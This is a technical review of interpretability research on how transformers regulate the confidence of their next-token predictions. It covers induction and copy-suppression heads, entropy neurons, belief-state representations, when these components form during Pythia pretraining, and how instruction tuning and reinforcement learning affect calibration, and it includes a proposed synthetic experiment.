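In a Markov chain, the probability of the next token depends only on the current one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences of 100 tokens, mostly with a vocabulary of two or three. Each sequence came from a new chain with random transition probabilities, so the model had to estimate the chain from the sequence itself. If token $i$ has occurred $N_i$ times before, and $j$ followed it $c_{ij}$ times, the ideal prediction with a vocabulary of $k$ tokens is

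$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens, a token that came next 3 out of 3 times should get a probability of 67%, and one that came next 30 out of 30 times should get 94%.

The models first gave every token the same probability, then matched each token's probability to its share of the sequence so far (its unigram frequency). After a plateau, they quickly switched to the correct solution, which predicts from counts of adjacent token pairs. This solution uses statistical induction heads, which attend to all the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. A one-layer model never made the switch. When Edelman and colleagues changed the data so that unigram counts were useless, two-layer models learned much faster, so the simpler solution seems to delay the better one.

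In these tasks, most of the confidence comes from the same computation that produces the answer. If a token followed on 70% of occasions, about 70% of the head's attention goes to copies of that token. But attention weights add up to one, so an ideal head has the same output for 3 of 3 occurrences as for 30 of 30. To make a less confident prediction after only three occurrences, the model has to represent how many there were. It could do this with a separate component or by leaving some attention on other positions. The experiments don't show which, because they measured predictions only at the last token, when each token has usually occurred many times and the correction is small.

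These models couldn't have had entropy neurons or token-frequency neurons, because they had no MLPs. Edelman and colleagues didn't look for copy suppression either.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) uses a different task to compare a model's confidence with the ideal at every position. The model sees examples from a random one-to-one matching between inputs and outputs, so each new pair rules out one output for later inputs. With $V$ outputs, the ideal entropy for the $k$-th new input is $\log_2(V-k+1)$ bits. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters came within 0.003 bits of this on average. As in Othello, a network can do this without a component that regulates confidence, by giving every remaining option the same high logit.

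*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) reports that in such experiments calibration kept improving after the attention patterns had stopped visibly changing. Meanwhile, the value vectors, which determine what a head writes when it attends to a token, spread out along a curve that tracked the ideal entropy (correlation above 0.9). This suggests that the heads that compute the answer also encode the model's confidence in it, though the correlation doesn't rule out a later adjustment to that confidence.

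### Hidden Markov processes

In a hidden Markov process, each token depends on a state that the model never sees. An ideal predictor keeps a belief $\eta$, which gives each possible state a probability, and updates it after each token $x$:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the new belief adds up to one.

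In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a process with three states and the tokens A, B and C. Each state emits its own token 77% of the time and persists 90% of the time. If an observer starts out considering all three states equally likely, seeing one A raises the probability of A's state to 85%, and a second A raises it to 97%. The ideal probability that the next token is A rises from 33% to 67% and then 76%. It can never exceed 77%, because even an observer who knew the process was in A's state would see A next only 77% of the time.

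Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream, then fitted a linear map from the stream's final state to the ideal beliefs. The map recovered the beliefs closely, including the fractal pattern they form, and the fit collapsed when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. The belief determines both the most likely token and its probability, so this network probably computes confidence as part of computing its answer. The fit was about equally good before and after the final normalization, so the information about confidence is present before an entropy neuron could act through the normalization's denominator. The researchers didn't test whether the model uses these beliefs, and they didn't look for separate components that regulate confidence.

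Searching the weights for entropy neurons would not help here. With three tokens, only two differences between logits matter, so at least 62 of the 64 directions have no effect on the probabilities. A random neuron would therefore have a null-space fraction $\rho$ of about 0.98, compared with 0.125 in GPT-2 small. Ablating neurons with the normalization frozen would still work.

Later papers extend the result. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information between positions to build the belief. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained a transformer on two random processes that influence each other and recovered a separate belief about each with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992.

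The match is looser in more realistic settings. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid an eight-state process in a text corpus and trained a model on it. Beliefs recovered from the best layer had an $R^2$ of only 0.49, and their most probable state was correct 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave sequences from 40 hidden Markov processes to Qwen3.5-9B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. The ideal beliefs were easy to recover from its residual stream, but its output probabilities matched those of a simpler predictor.

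A belief can therefore be present in the network without fully determining the output, so other components could change the confidence. None of these papers appears to test for entropy neurons, token-frequency neurons or copy suppression. Qwen3.5-9B would be a good first model to test, since ablating its last-layer neurons would show whether they account for any of the gap between belief and output.

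### Arithmetic with wrong labels

Another way to add randomness is to replace some of the training labels with random ones, as *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) does for addition modulo 97. With 35% of the training labels wrong and no weight decay, a two-layer network memorized the wrong labels and still got nearly all unseen pairs right. With strong weight decay, it gave the correct answer even for the mislabelled pairs.

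The network used largely separate neurons for the rule and the memorized errors. When Doshi and colleagues removed the neurons with the least periodic weights, the network stopped reproducing the errors but still followed the rule. Both groups of neurons produce answers rather than regulate confidence. In some networks, the researchers added batch normalization, which learned to scale down the memorizing neurons, but that scaling doesn't depend on how uncertain a particular input is. They also trained with squared error, so the outputs were not softmax probabilities.

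Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on addition modulo 113 with cross-entropy loss. If 30% of the labels are wrong and the network can't memorize which, it should give the true answer a probability of 70% and each of the other 112 answers 0.27%. The true answer's logit must then exceed each of the others by 5.6 for every input, so the output weights can set this margin once, without a separate component to regulate confidence.

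Liu and Lu's smaller networks behaved roughly like this. They often predicted the true answer for mislabelled pairs and, according to the researchers, lowered their probabilities to match how often the labels were right. Larger networks memorized the errors and became more confident, and with stronger weight decay this change happened at larger sizes. But Liu and Lu inferred confidence from the loss on unseen pairs, which also depends on accuracy, so a calibration curve would be better evidence. Their two-layer networks had no normalization, so they couldn't have had working entropy neurons. Neither study looked for confidence-regulation components.

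In both studies, the wrong labels also stayed the same throughout training. A large enough network can memorize such labels, which removes the uncertainty. To preserve it, the program would have to draw a new label each time a pair appears.

### Copying that sometimes fails

The best evidence for a separate component comes from copying tasks. In the data for *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), each trigger token is always followed by the same token within a sequence, but that token varies between sequences. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) added noise, so that a generic token sometimes follows the trigger instead. Attention learned to copy the correct token, while the MLPs learned to predict the noise token.

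The MLPs therefore lower the model's confidence in the copied token by raising a competing token's logit. Unlike entropy neurons, they favour one particular token. Storing the two kinds of information separately isn't necessary, because a model without MLPs stored both in its attention value matrix.

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) varied how reliable copying is. They trained 60 small models on data that controlled how often the first token of an earlier pair reappeared and how often the second token then followed. When first tokens reappeared at 10% of positions, induction heads formed if the second token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. Each model was trained at only one level of reliability, so a fixed level of confidence would have been enough, and the researchers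 measured copying rather than calibration.

### A proposed test with repeats that break off

A better test for regulators would vary the reliability of copying within a single model. The design below is a proposal, and no published study appears to have run it. Each training sequence has three parts:

1. A marker token indicates the probability $p$ that the repeat breaks off at each step, which is 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 or 0.5.
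2. A passage follows, made of 100 different tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000.
3. After a separator, a repeat starts at a random point in the passage. At each step it continues with probability $1-p$. Otherwise, a random wrong token appears and the sequence ends.

Every sequence is new, so the model can't memorize where repeats end. The loss counts only predictions within the repeat, after its first token, with equal total weight for each marker. If $c$ is the token that would continue the repeat and $V$ is the vocabulary size, the ideal prediction is

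$$q(c) = 1-p, \qquad q(t) = \frac{p}{V-1} \quad \text{for } t \neq c$$

and the lowest possible average loss is

$$L_{\min}(p) = -(1-p)\ln(1-p) - p\ln p + p\ln(V-1)$$

| $p$ | Ideal probability of the copied token | Its logit lead over each other token | Lowest possible loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 11.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 9.9 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 8.3 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 6.9 | 4.15 |

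The copied token is always the best guess, so the marker should affect only the confidence. A model that ignored the marker would do best with 81% confidence everywhere, which gives an average loss of 1.80 nats. The four minimum losses average 1.67 nats, so adjusting confidence to the marker can reduce the average loss by up to 0.12 nats.

A copying head could make this adjustment itself by attending less to the copied token when $p$ is high. Researchers could make a separate regulator more likely by replacing the single marker with several tokens from which the model needs a few layers to compute $p$. Copying heads in early layers would then act before the model had computed $p$, so they could not adjust for it.

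Comparing the model's confidence with $1-p$ for each marker would show whether it regulates its confidence, but not how. To find the component responsible, researchers could run two sequences with the same passage and different markers, then transfer one component's output at a time from one run to the other. They should change only its direct path to the logits, because a later regulator might respond to the copying heads. The possible results are:

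- If transferring the copying heads' output also transfers the confidence, the answer computation carries it.
- If a last-layer neuron transfers the confidence, but not when the final normalization is frozen, it is an entropy neuron.
- If a head attends to the copied token and lowers its logit, and stops when the researchers ablate the copying heads, it is a copy-suppression head.

When all tokens are equally common, these mechanisms can't be told apart by their output probabilities. If $p$ rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the copied token's logit lead must fall from 11.5 to 6.9. Multiplying every logit by 0.6 and subtracting 4.6 from the copied token's logit both achieve this, and they produce the same probabilities.

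Skewed token frequencies would distinguish a copy-suppression head from an entropy neuron. Suppose one wrong token is 100 times as likely as another when a repeat breaks off. That ratio should be the same for every $p$, and a copy-suppression head preserves it by lowering only the copied token's logit. An entropy neuron that multiplies all the logits by 0.6 reduces the ratio to about 16, so another component, perhaps a token-frequency neuron, would have to restore it.

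### What to vary

Researchers should change one factor at a time, since several of them could produce the same components.

| Factor | Comparison | What the outcomes would show |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | $p$ always 0, always 0.19, or varying | Regulators only with varying $p$ would support the incentive argument. A hedging component that lasts at $p = 0$ would count against it. |
| Token frequencies | Equal or skewed | Token-frequency neurons should appear only with skewed frequencies. If they don't appear there either, the model restores the ratios in another way. |
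| Normalization | With or without the final normalization | Equally good calibration without it would mean that entropy neurons are only one way to regulate confidence. |
| Dropout | With or without dropout on the residual stream | If dropout enlarges the null space but adds no entropy neurons, a larger null space is not enough to produce them. |
| Weight decay | None, weak or strong | Regulators without weight decay would show that they don't depend on a penalty for large weights. |
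| Model size | More layers, or a wider residual stream | Regulators only in deeper models would suggest that they need layers after the copying heads. If they disappear in larger models, they may make up for limited capacity. |

The residual stream should be much narrower than the vocabulary. With a width of 128 and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, the unembedding matrix has a null space only if training produces one, as it does in GPT-2. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the matrix would have a null space regardless of training.

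Some of these changes could also affect how well the model copies. Aoyama and colleagues found that, near the limit where induction heads stop forming, the heads formed in models trained on one of their synthetic datasets with skewed token frequencies but on none with more even frequencies. Copying in the proposed task is 81% reliable on average, which should be well above that limit, but researchers should check that copying is equally strong in both conditions. Urdshals and Urdshals found that their sorting network learned more slowly without LayerNorm, so researchers should compare models with and without normalization at the same distance from the lowest possible loss.

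Each condition also needs a model trained from scratch. Urdshals and Urdshals took a network that had a suppressing head and trained it further on lists that normally lead to a different solution, but the head remained.

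## When the components form during pretraining

To find out when a component forms, researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Much of this work uses the Pythia models, which have 154 public checkpoints each. Each model was trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or 300 billion tokens in total. Most of the changes described here happened in the first 5% of training. Language models first rely on overall token frequencies. Pythia models then develop harmful copying of names from the prompt, and later the suppression that corrects it. Nobody appears to have measured when entropy neurons or token-frequency neurons form.

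### Token frequencies first

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained four language models, including a version of GPT-2, and tested each at about 200 points during training. In all four, the predictions moved closer to the unigram distribution early on and then away from it. While moving away, they kept approaching the bigram distribution, which also takes neighbouring tokens into account, and later moved away from that too. The unigram stage was clearest in the two models with an older, non-transformer design.

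The models moved toward the token frequencies even when this made them worse at predicting rare words. For "lollipop", the loss rose above that of random guessing. Training still favours this shift because it lowers the average loss. In the earlier three-token example, going from equal probabilities to the true frequencies lowers the average loss even though it raises the loss on "saffron" from 1.10 to 4.61 nats.

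Chang and Bergen measured only the models' outputs, so their result doesn't show that token-frequency neurons form at this stage. A model can predict the same token frequencies after every context using only a constant bias, such as the one from GPT-2's $\beta$. The attention-only models that Edelman and colleagues trained on Markov chains also went through a unigram stage, although they had no neurons. Token-frequency neurons become useful once the bias toward these frequencies has to vary with context, so they may form later, but this is an inference.

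Confidence keeps growing after the unigram stage. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) reports that the entropy of next-token predictions fell consistently throughout pretraining. The models' loss fell too, so the lower entropy doesn't mean they became overconfident. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that average entropy equalled average loss at the end of pretraining in Pythia and OLMo 2 models. In OLMo 2, they already matched at the end of the first, main stage. Both measurements were taken late in training, so they don't show when the match began. They also don't show which components produced it.

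### A changing unembedding matrix

A model's output can be a misleading guide to when a component formed, because the unembedding matrix is also still changing. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked this matrix in three Pythia models and found that it reorganized most between steps 512 and 1,600. In the 6.9B model at step 512, a simple classifier trained on the final hidden state could almost always tell whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" was still at chance.

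To test whether the unembedding matrix caused such delays, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast this matrix learned. The faster it learned, the sooner the outputs reflected the information already in the hidden states.

Direct logit attribution has the same problem because it also uses the unembedding matrix. At an early checkpoint, it can make a head look inactive when the head is already writing useful information. Attention weights don't pass through the unembedding matrix, so they are a safer guide to when a head becomes active.

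### Copying and suppression heads

Tigges and colleagues scored the heads in the name-completion circuits of Pythia models throughout training. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens (about step 1,000). Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and copy-suppression heads appeared over a similar period, but at varying speeds and strengths. The timing was similar across model sizes.

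These results don't show whether copying or suppression comes first. The copy-suppression score, which was 76.9% for head 10.7, doesn't depend on the size of a head's effect. In part of their analysis, Tigges and colleagues accepted heads that scored above 10%, a low threshold given that many ordinary late heads in GPT-2 small scored above 50%. They also caution that circuits found at early checkpoints, before the model can do the task, are generally not meaningful.

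The copying test for name movers has a different limitation, since a head that copies the wrong name can also pass it. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 began to pass the test after about 4 billion tokens. Dahiya and Blondin list it among the heads that were pushing the model toward the wrong name at about that point.

### A window below chance

Dahiya and Blondin tested Pythia models on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". They measured how often a model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one, so guessing would score 50%. Early in training, the models came to rank the repeated name higher on most prompts. Pythia 160M was right on only 31.7% of prompts at step 2,000, when the right name's logit was on average 0.75 lower than the repeated name's. By the end of training, its accuracy was close to 100% and the right name's logit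 was on average 3.79 higher. The 410M model's accuracy fell to 29.3% at step 2,000, and the 1B model's fell to 36.3% at step 1,000.

Meanwhile, the 160M model kept improving at ordinary prediction. Its loss on a fixed sample of text from the Pile fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

The dip also appeared in nine other training runs of Pythia 160M, which differed in their random seed, data order or starting weights. Their lowest accuracies ranged from 14.7% to 36.3% and averaged 27.7%. The dip also remained when the prompts changed. At step 2,000, the original 160M model scored 34.2% with new names and sentence templates, and 7.5% with names two tokens long.

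Even at the low point, Pythia 160M gave both names low probabilities, averaging 2.4% for the repeated name and 1.2% for the right one. On 98.7% of prompts, its top prediction was some other token.

### What pushes the model toward the wrong name

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin first replaced the residual stream at the second "John", in layers 3 to 5 of Pythia 160M, with the one from a prompt with a different name there. This raised the logit difference by 0.95 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.12 at the end of training. Random vectors of the same length had almost the same effects. Information at the second "John" therefore hurts the model's performance early in training, but the model depends on it later.

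To find the heads responsible, they replaced the output of each head in turn and kept those whose replacement helped the model predict the right name, which left 21 of the 144 heads in Pythia 160M. On prompts with other names and templates, they then replaced the outputs of all the selected heads with averages from prompts in which no name repeats. Averaging over many names reduces the risk that a replacement helps just by introducing a competing name.

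The replacement raised the logit difference at all four low points Dahiya and Blondin tested. The gains were 0.80 in Pythia 160M, 0.29 in the 410M model, 0.38 in the 1B model and 0.18 in a second 160M model, which they had trained separately and saved more often. The evidence is weakest for this last model, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.362. They also checked whether the right name gained on both the repeated name and an unrelated third one. By this stricter measure, the gain was clearly above zero only in the original 160M model and the 410M model.

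Another test showed that these heads copy names, promoting whichever name they read. Dahiya and Blondin left the prompt unchanged but replaced what the heads read at the first "John" with what they would have read from another name. In Pythia 160M, the logit of the repeated name fell by 2.0 and the logit of the substituted name rose by 2.3.

The result is also fairly specific to the selected heads. The researchers built 200 comparison sets from other heads with similar attention patterns and outputs. In the original 160M model, replacing the selected heads raised the logit difference by 1.09 on a new set of prompts, while no comparison set raised it by more than 0.06. In the second 160M model, however, replacing the best comparison set had almost the same effect as replacing the selected heads (0.316 against 0.319).

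### Suppression develops later

At the end of training, Dahiya and Blondin mean-ablated each head to find the one that contributed most to the right answer. In Pythia 160M this was head 8.9, which attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John". Without it, the logit difference falls from 3.79 to 1.13. They then measured the same head at earlier checkpoints:

| Step | Tokens seen (billions) | Loss on text from the Pile | Attention of head 8.9 to the second "John" | Its output projected onto "John" |
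|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.1 | not reported | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 3.73 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 | 4.2 | 3.14 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 2.96 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| 5,000 | 10.5 | 2.80 | 0.692 | −4.59 |
| 143,000 | 300 | not reported | 0.934 | −6.22 |

The head was nearly inactive when accuracy was lowest, and its attention to the second "John" jumped within the next 1,000 steps. Attention weights don't depend on the unembedding matrix, so the matrix can't explain this jump.

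To test whether the head's later training would have helped the early model, Dahiya and Blondin copied its final weights into the step-2,000 model and left everything else unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, 35% of the total improvement by the end of training. Similar transplants recovered 68% in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model. Transplanting eight other heads together recovered at most 11%. Multiplying the output of the untrained head 8.9 by 16 left accuracy at only 36%, so the head had to learn a new function, not just strengthen its existing one.

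The transplants also suggest that the early network already provides much of the information the mature head needs, so missing inputs are unlikely to be the only reason suppression develops late.

To compare copying and suppression on the same scale, the researchers applied the same intervention to a group of copying heads and a group of suppressing heads in the second 160M model. Copying was already reliably harmful at step 1,800, the first checkpoint in the comparison, so it may have become harmful earlier. Suppression became reliably helpful at step 6,000.

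The components form in a similar order in two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford University. At step 1,500, replacing the first MLP's output with its output on a prompt without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 1.12 in one model and 1.47 in the other. Ablating the head that would later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect at that point, but by the end of training, ablating it lowered the logit difference by 1.93 and 1.51. Dahiya and Blondin didn't isolate copying heads in these models, so the evidence that copying comes first is only from Pythia.

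### Whether this is copy suppression

Like head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, head 8.9 attends to a name and lowers its logit, but it does so for the wrong name, whereas head 10.7 does so for the right one.

Nobody has shown that the two heads work the same way. McDougall and colleagues report that on the name task, the negative heads in GPT-2 small depend entirely on the name movers, as copy suppression requires. Dahiya and Blondin didn't test whether head 8.9 depends on earlier copying. It can't respond to the output of nine of the 21 copying heads they found in Pythia 160M, because those nine are in layer 8 or later.

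Head 8.9 may respond to the repetition of the name instead. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the first MLP's output with its output on a prompt without a repeated name, the head's attention to the second "John" fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Almost all of this effect reached the head through other components. These could include copying heads, which would be consistent with copy suppression. Ablating the earlier copying heads in the final model and measuring head 8.9's attention would help distinguish the two explanations.

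The order in which the heads develop fits both McDougall and colleagues' hypothesis that suppression forms to correct naive copying and the hypothesis that it forms to curb overconfidence. Under either hypothesis, copying has to exist before a head can correct it. At the low point, the model gave both names low probabilities, so it wasn't overconfident about them, although it may have been overconfident about copied tokens in ordinary text.

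### Why copying might come first

One explanation is that copying is useful more often than its exceptions are, so the model learns it first. Dahiya and Blondin tested a simple version of this idea by training tiny transformers on three-symbol sequences, where the right answer was usually the last symbol. In 2% to 10% of sequences, the last symbol repeated the first, and the right answer was the middle one. In all ten runs, accuracy on these exceptions fell below chance at some point.

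They also trained eight-layer models on Wikipedia text, with some sequences replaced by name prompts. When 5% or 15% of sequences were name prompts, accuracy on new names fell to about 46% and then recovered to about 90%. When 30% were, accuracy was already above chance at the first test after training began. With no name prompts, the models never learned the task, and accuracy in the main run ended at 28%. The dip therefore depends on how often name prompts appear in the training data.

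Neither experiment tested whether suppression forms in response to copying. Dahiya and Blondin leave the cause open and suggest changing how copying develops during training, then measuring the effect on suppression. If suppression forms to correct copying, delaying copying should also delay suppression.

### Entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons

No published study appears to track entropy neurons or the effective null space across checkpoints. Stolfo and colleagues found the null space in the finished GPT-2 small, but it must have formed during training. GPT-2's weights start out random, and a random matrix of this size has no directions with singular values near zero. Its smallest singular value is about

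$$\frac{\sqrt{50257}-\sqrt{768}}{\sqrt{50257}+\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.78$$

times its largest.

The timing is harder to infer. He and colleagues found that the top directions of Pythia's unembedding matrix moved most before step 512, but entropy neurons use the bottom ones. Weight decay alone would take much longer to form the null space by shrinking unused directions. With a constant learning rate of 0.0006 and a decay strength of 0.1, it would take about 77,000 steps to reduce a weight to 1% of its original size. The loss could also shrink these directions, which would speed up the process.

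*The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 and LLaMA models, the relative sizes of the weight matrices' singular values settled long before the weights did. This is weak evidence that the null space forms early, because the study compared whole sets of singular values using cosine similarity, which hardly changes when a few values shrink. If 768 equal singular values became 756 equal ones and 12 zeros, the similarity would still be 0.99.

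In GPT-2 small, entropy neurons' response to repeated text depends on induction heads. Induction heads form in Pythia after about 2 billion tokens of training. If Pythia's entropy neurons work the same way, they can't respond to repetition before then, though they could already regulate confidence in other contexts.

The closest evidence on when token-frequency neurons form comes from the rare-token neurons in Pythia. Liu and colleagues report that all neurons were similar at first, and that the rare-token neurons gradually became distinct during training. This group may include several kinds of neurons, so we can't tell from this when token-frequency neurons in particular form.

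Researchers could find out when entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons form by repeating Stolfo and colleagues' tests at each checkpoint. The Stanford GPT-2 models may be better than Pythia for studying entropy neurons, because the normalization accounts for more of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 small than in Pythia.

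## Whether instruction tuning and reinforcement learning change these components

After pretraining, most models go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and solve problems. Post-training usually makes a model's token probabilities less well calibrated. It could do so by altering the components that regulate confidence, the signals those components receive, or other parts of the network. Researchers have measured the loss of calibration in many models, but for entropy neurons they have compared only weights, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

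### Calibration before and after post-training

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) credits OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 with first observing the effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, to test six newer open models before and after post-training. It compared the probabilities each model gave the four answer letters with how often each answer was right. Each post-trained model was run once with the base model's plain prompt and once with its own chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns.

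| Model | Base: calibration error (points) | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. The chat template added another 2.7 points of error, so most of the increase comes from the changed weights rather than the prompt format. The increase varies widely. Xiao and colleagues found the official post-trained Llama 3.1 8B decently calibrated in their own tests, and chose a different version of the model partly for that reason.

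### What each kind of training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example responses with the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses with one marked as better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first learns a reward from these pairs, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on them directly. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes its own solutions to problems, such as mathematics problems, and gets a reward when the final answer is right.

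The calibration theorem covers losses such as cross-entropy, so it gives a reason to expect calibration after supervised tuning, but not after preference tuning or reinforcement learning on checkable answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised tuning, and one with supervised tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The comparison covers only one base model and its tuned versions, and it doesn't test reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

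The same paper found that calibration also depends on how a model answers. Many post-trained models were overconfident, but they were underconfident, like base models, when they reasoned step by step on school mathematics problems. The paper measured confidence as the share of sampled responses that gave the most common answer. For base models, that answer was almost always right, but many individual samples were wrong, so the share was lower than the answer's accuracy.

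Xiao and colleagues attribute the effect of preference optimization to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one response, a model that matched their preferences would favour it 70 to 30, but trained models tend to favour it much more strongly. This overconfidence carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the models put most of their probability on one letter whether or not it is right. The loss may encourage this because, if the data contain only one judgement per pair, they record no disagreement about which response is better, and a larger margin for the preferred response always lowers the loss.

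Supervised tuning can also make a model too confident if the training repeats the same examples many times. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that average entropy fell from 0.227 nats after one pass to 0.120 after 5.8 passes. Reinforcement learning then widened the gap between the two versions. The paper measured entropy rather than calibration, so the fall could partly reflect better predictions.

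Reinforcement learning on checkable answers favours certainty even when the right answer is uncertain. In the earlier weekday example, "Monday" is right 60% of the time and "Tuesday" 40%. A calibrated model that samples its answer is right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, while one that always answers "Monday" is right 60% of the time. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model puts all its probability on "Monday".

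In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the model generally gave its correct solutions a higher probability per token than its incorrect ones. After training, both probabilities were higher and the gap between them was smaller. They then added a term to the training objective that rewarded either low or high entropy. Rewarding low entropy made the model more overconfident, and rewarding high entropy made it less so.

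Reasoning can improve without the fall in entropy. When Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its starting level, accuracy on a set of competition problems ended higher than without this control. Entropy also depended on details of the algorithm. GRPO limits how far each update can raise a token's probability, and loosening this limit stopped entropy from falling and even increased it.

### Entropy neurons in base and post-trained models

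In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons explain the change in confidence. They selected the ten neurons with the lowest LogitVar from the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weight norm. They did this for the base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and for versions of the last two with supervised tuning only.

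Du and colleagues found that each tuned version shared at least eight of its ten entropy neurons with the base model. Llama 3.1 8B shared all ten with its supervised-tuned version and eight with its fully post-trained version. They then divided each neuron's weight norm by the logarithm of its LogitVar. For the shared neurons, this ratio changed by at most 0.0017 on average, compared with a typical value of 0.088. They conclude that entropy neurons can't account for the difference in confidence between base and tuned models.

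The overlap is far too large to be chance. About 3,600 neurons pass the weight-norm filter in Llama 3.1 8B, and two random sets of ten would share 0.03 neurons on average. But post-training often changes weights only slightly, so ten neurons selected by almost any property of their weights might overlap as much. Du and colleagues didn't report the overlap for other kinds of neurons.

Du and colleagues may also have missed some entropy neurons because they filtered for large weight norms. The candidates that *Context Copying Modulation* found in Llama 3 8B had low norms, and the closely related Llama 3.1 may have similar neurons. Du and colleagues also didn't check how much of each neuron's output lies in the null space, or whether its effect acts through the final normalization.

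### The same weights with different inputs

A larger problem is that neurons with the same output weights can have different activations, because activations also depend on the outputs of earlier layers. In the earlier example, an entropy neuron added a vector of norm 7.5 to the residual stream, raising the stream's norm from 10 to 12.5. If post-training halves the neuron's activation without changing its output weights, the norm rises only to 10.7, and every logit is 17% larger than before post-training. The probability of "saffron" rises from 0.77 to 0.82, but comparing the output weights would show no difference.

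Baroni and colleagues found such a mismatch in their control copy of GPT-2 medium. After fine-tuning, the top three entropy neurons still stood out by their weights, but ablating them had less effect. Although the fine-tuning used ordinary web text rather than instructions, this is the closest published experiment to a before-and-after ablation.

There is also good evidence that post-trained models' confidence depends on context. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports a median entropy of 0.02 nats when Llama 3.1 70B Instruct continued its own chat responses and 1.74 nats when it read web text without a chat template. Because chat responses might be easier to predict than web text, the paper also compares the model's entropy on responses that it and four other models wrote to the same 20 prompts. Entropy was lowest on its own responses, and lower still when these appeared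 in the assistant's turn. The base model showed no such difference between the Instruct model's responses and the other models' responses.

The weights are the same in all these contexts, so different activations must cause the changes in entropy. Different activations must also explain the result of an experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who placed an identical answer in either the user's or the assistant's turn and asked the model whether it was correct. The probability of "true" was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

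In OLMo 3 32B, the response to the model's own text was essentially absent in the base model and appeared after supervised tuning, but only in the assistant's turn. DPO extended it to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers strengthened it. Across other models, the response was near zero at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, so it may explain little in the smaller models that Du and colleagues compared.

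G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. Pushing activations in the first 40 of the model's 80 layers toward low surprise lowered the output entropy, and pushing them toward high surprise raised it. They don't know how the signal reaches the output. Entropy neurons could be the last step, since they read the residual stream after these layers, but the study didn't examine individual neurons.

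Some of the fall in entropy probably comes from the model settling on a topic in advance, which makes the next word more predictable without any change in the entropy neurons. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the post-trained model chose the same food far more often than the base model did. Entropy rose when the researchers started its answer with a different food.

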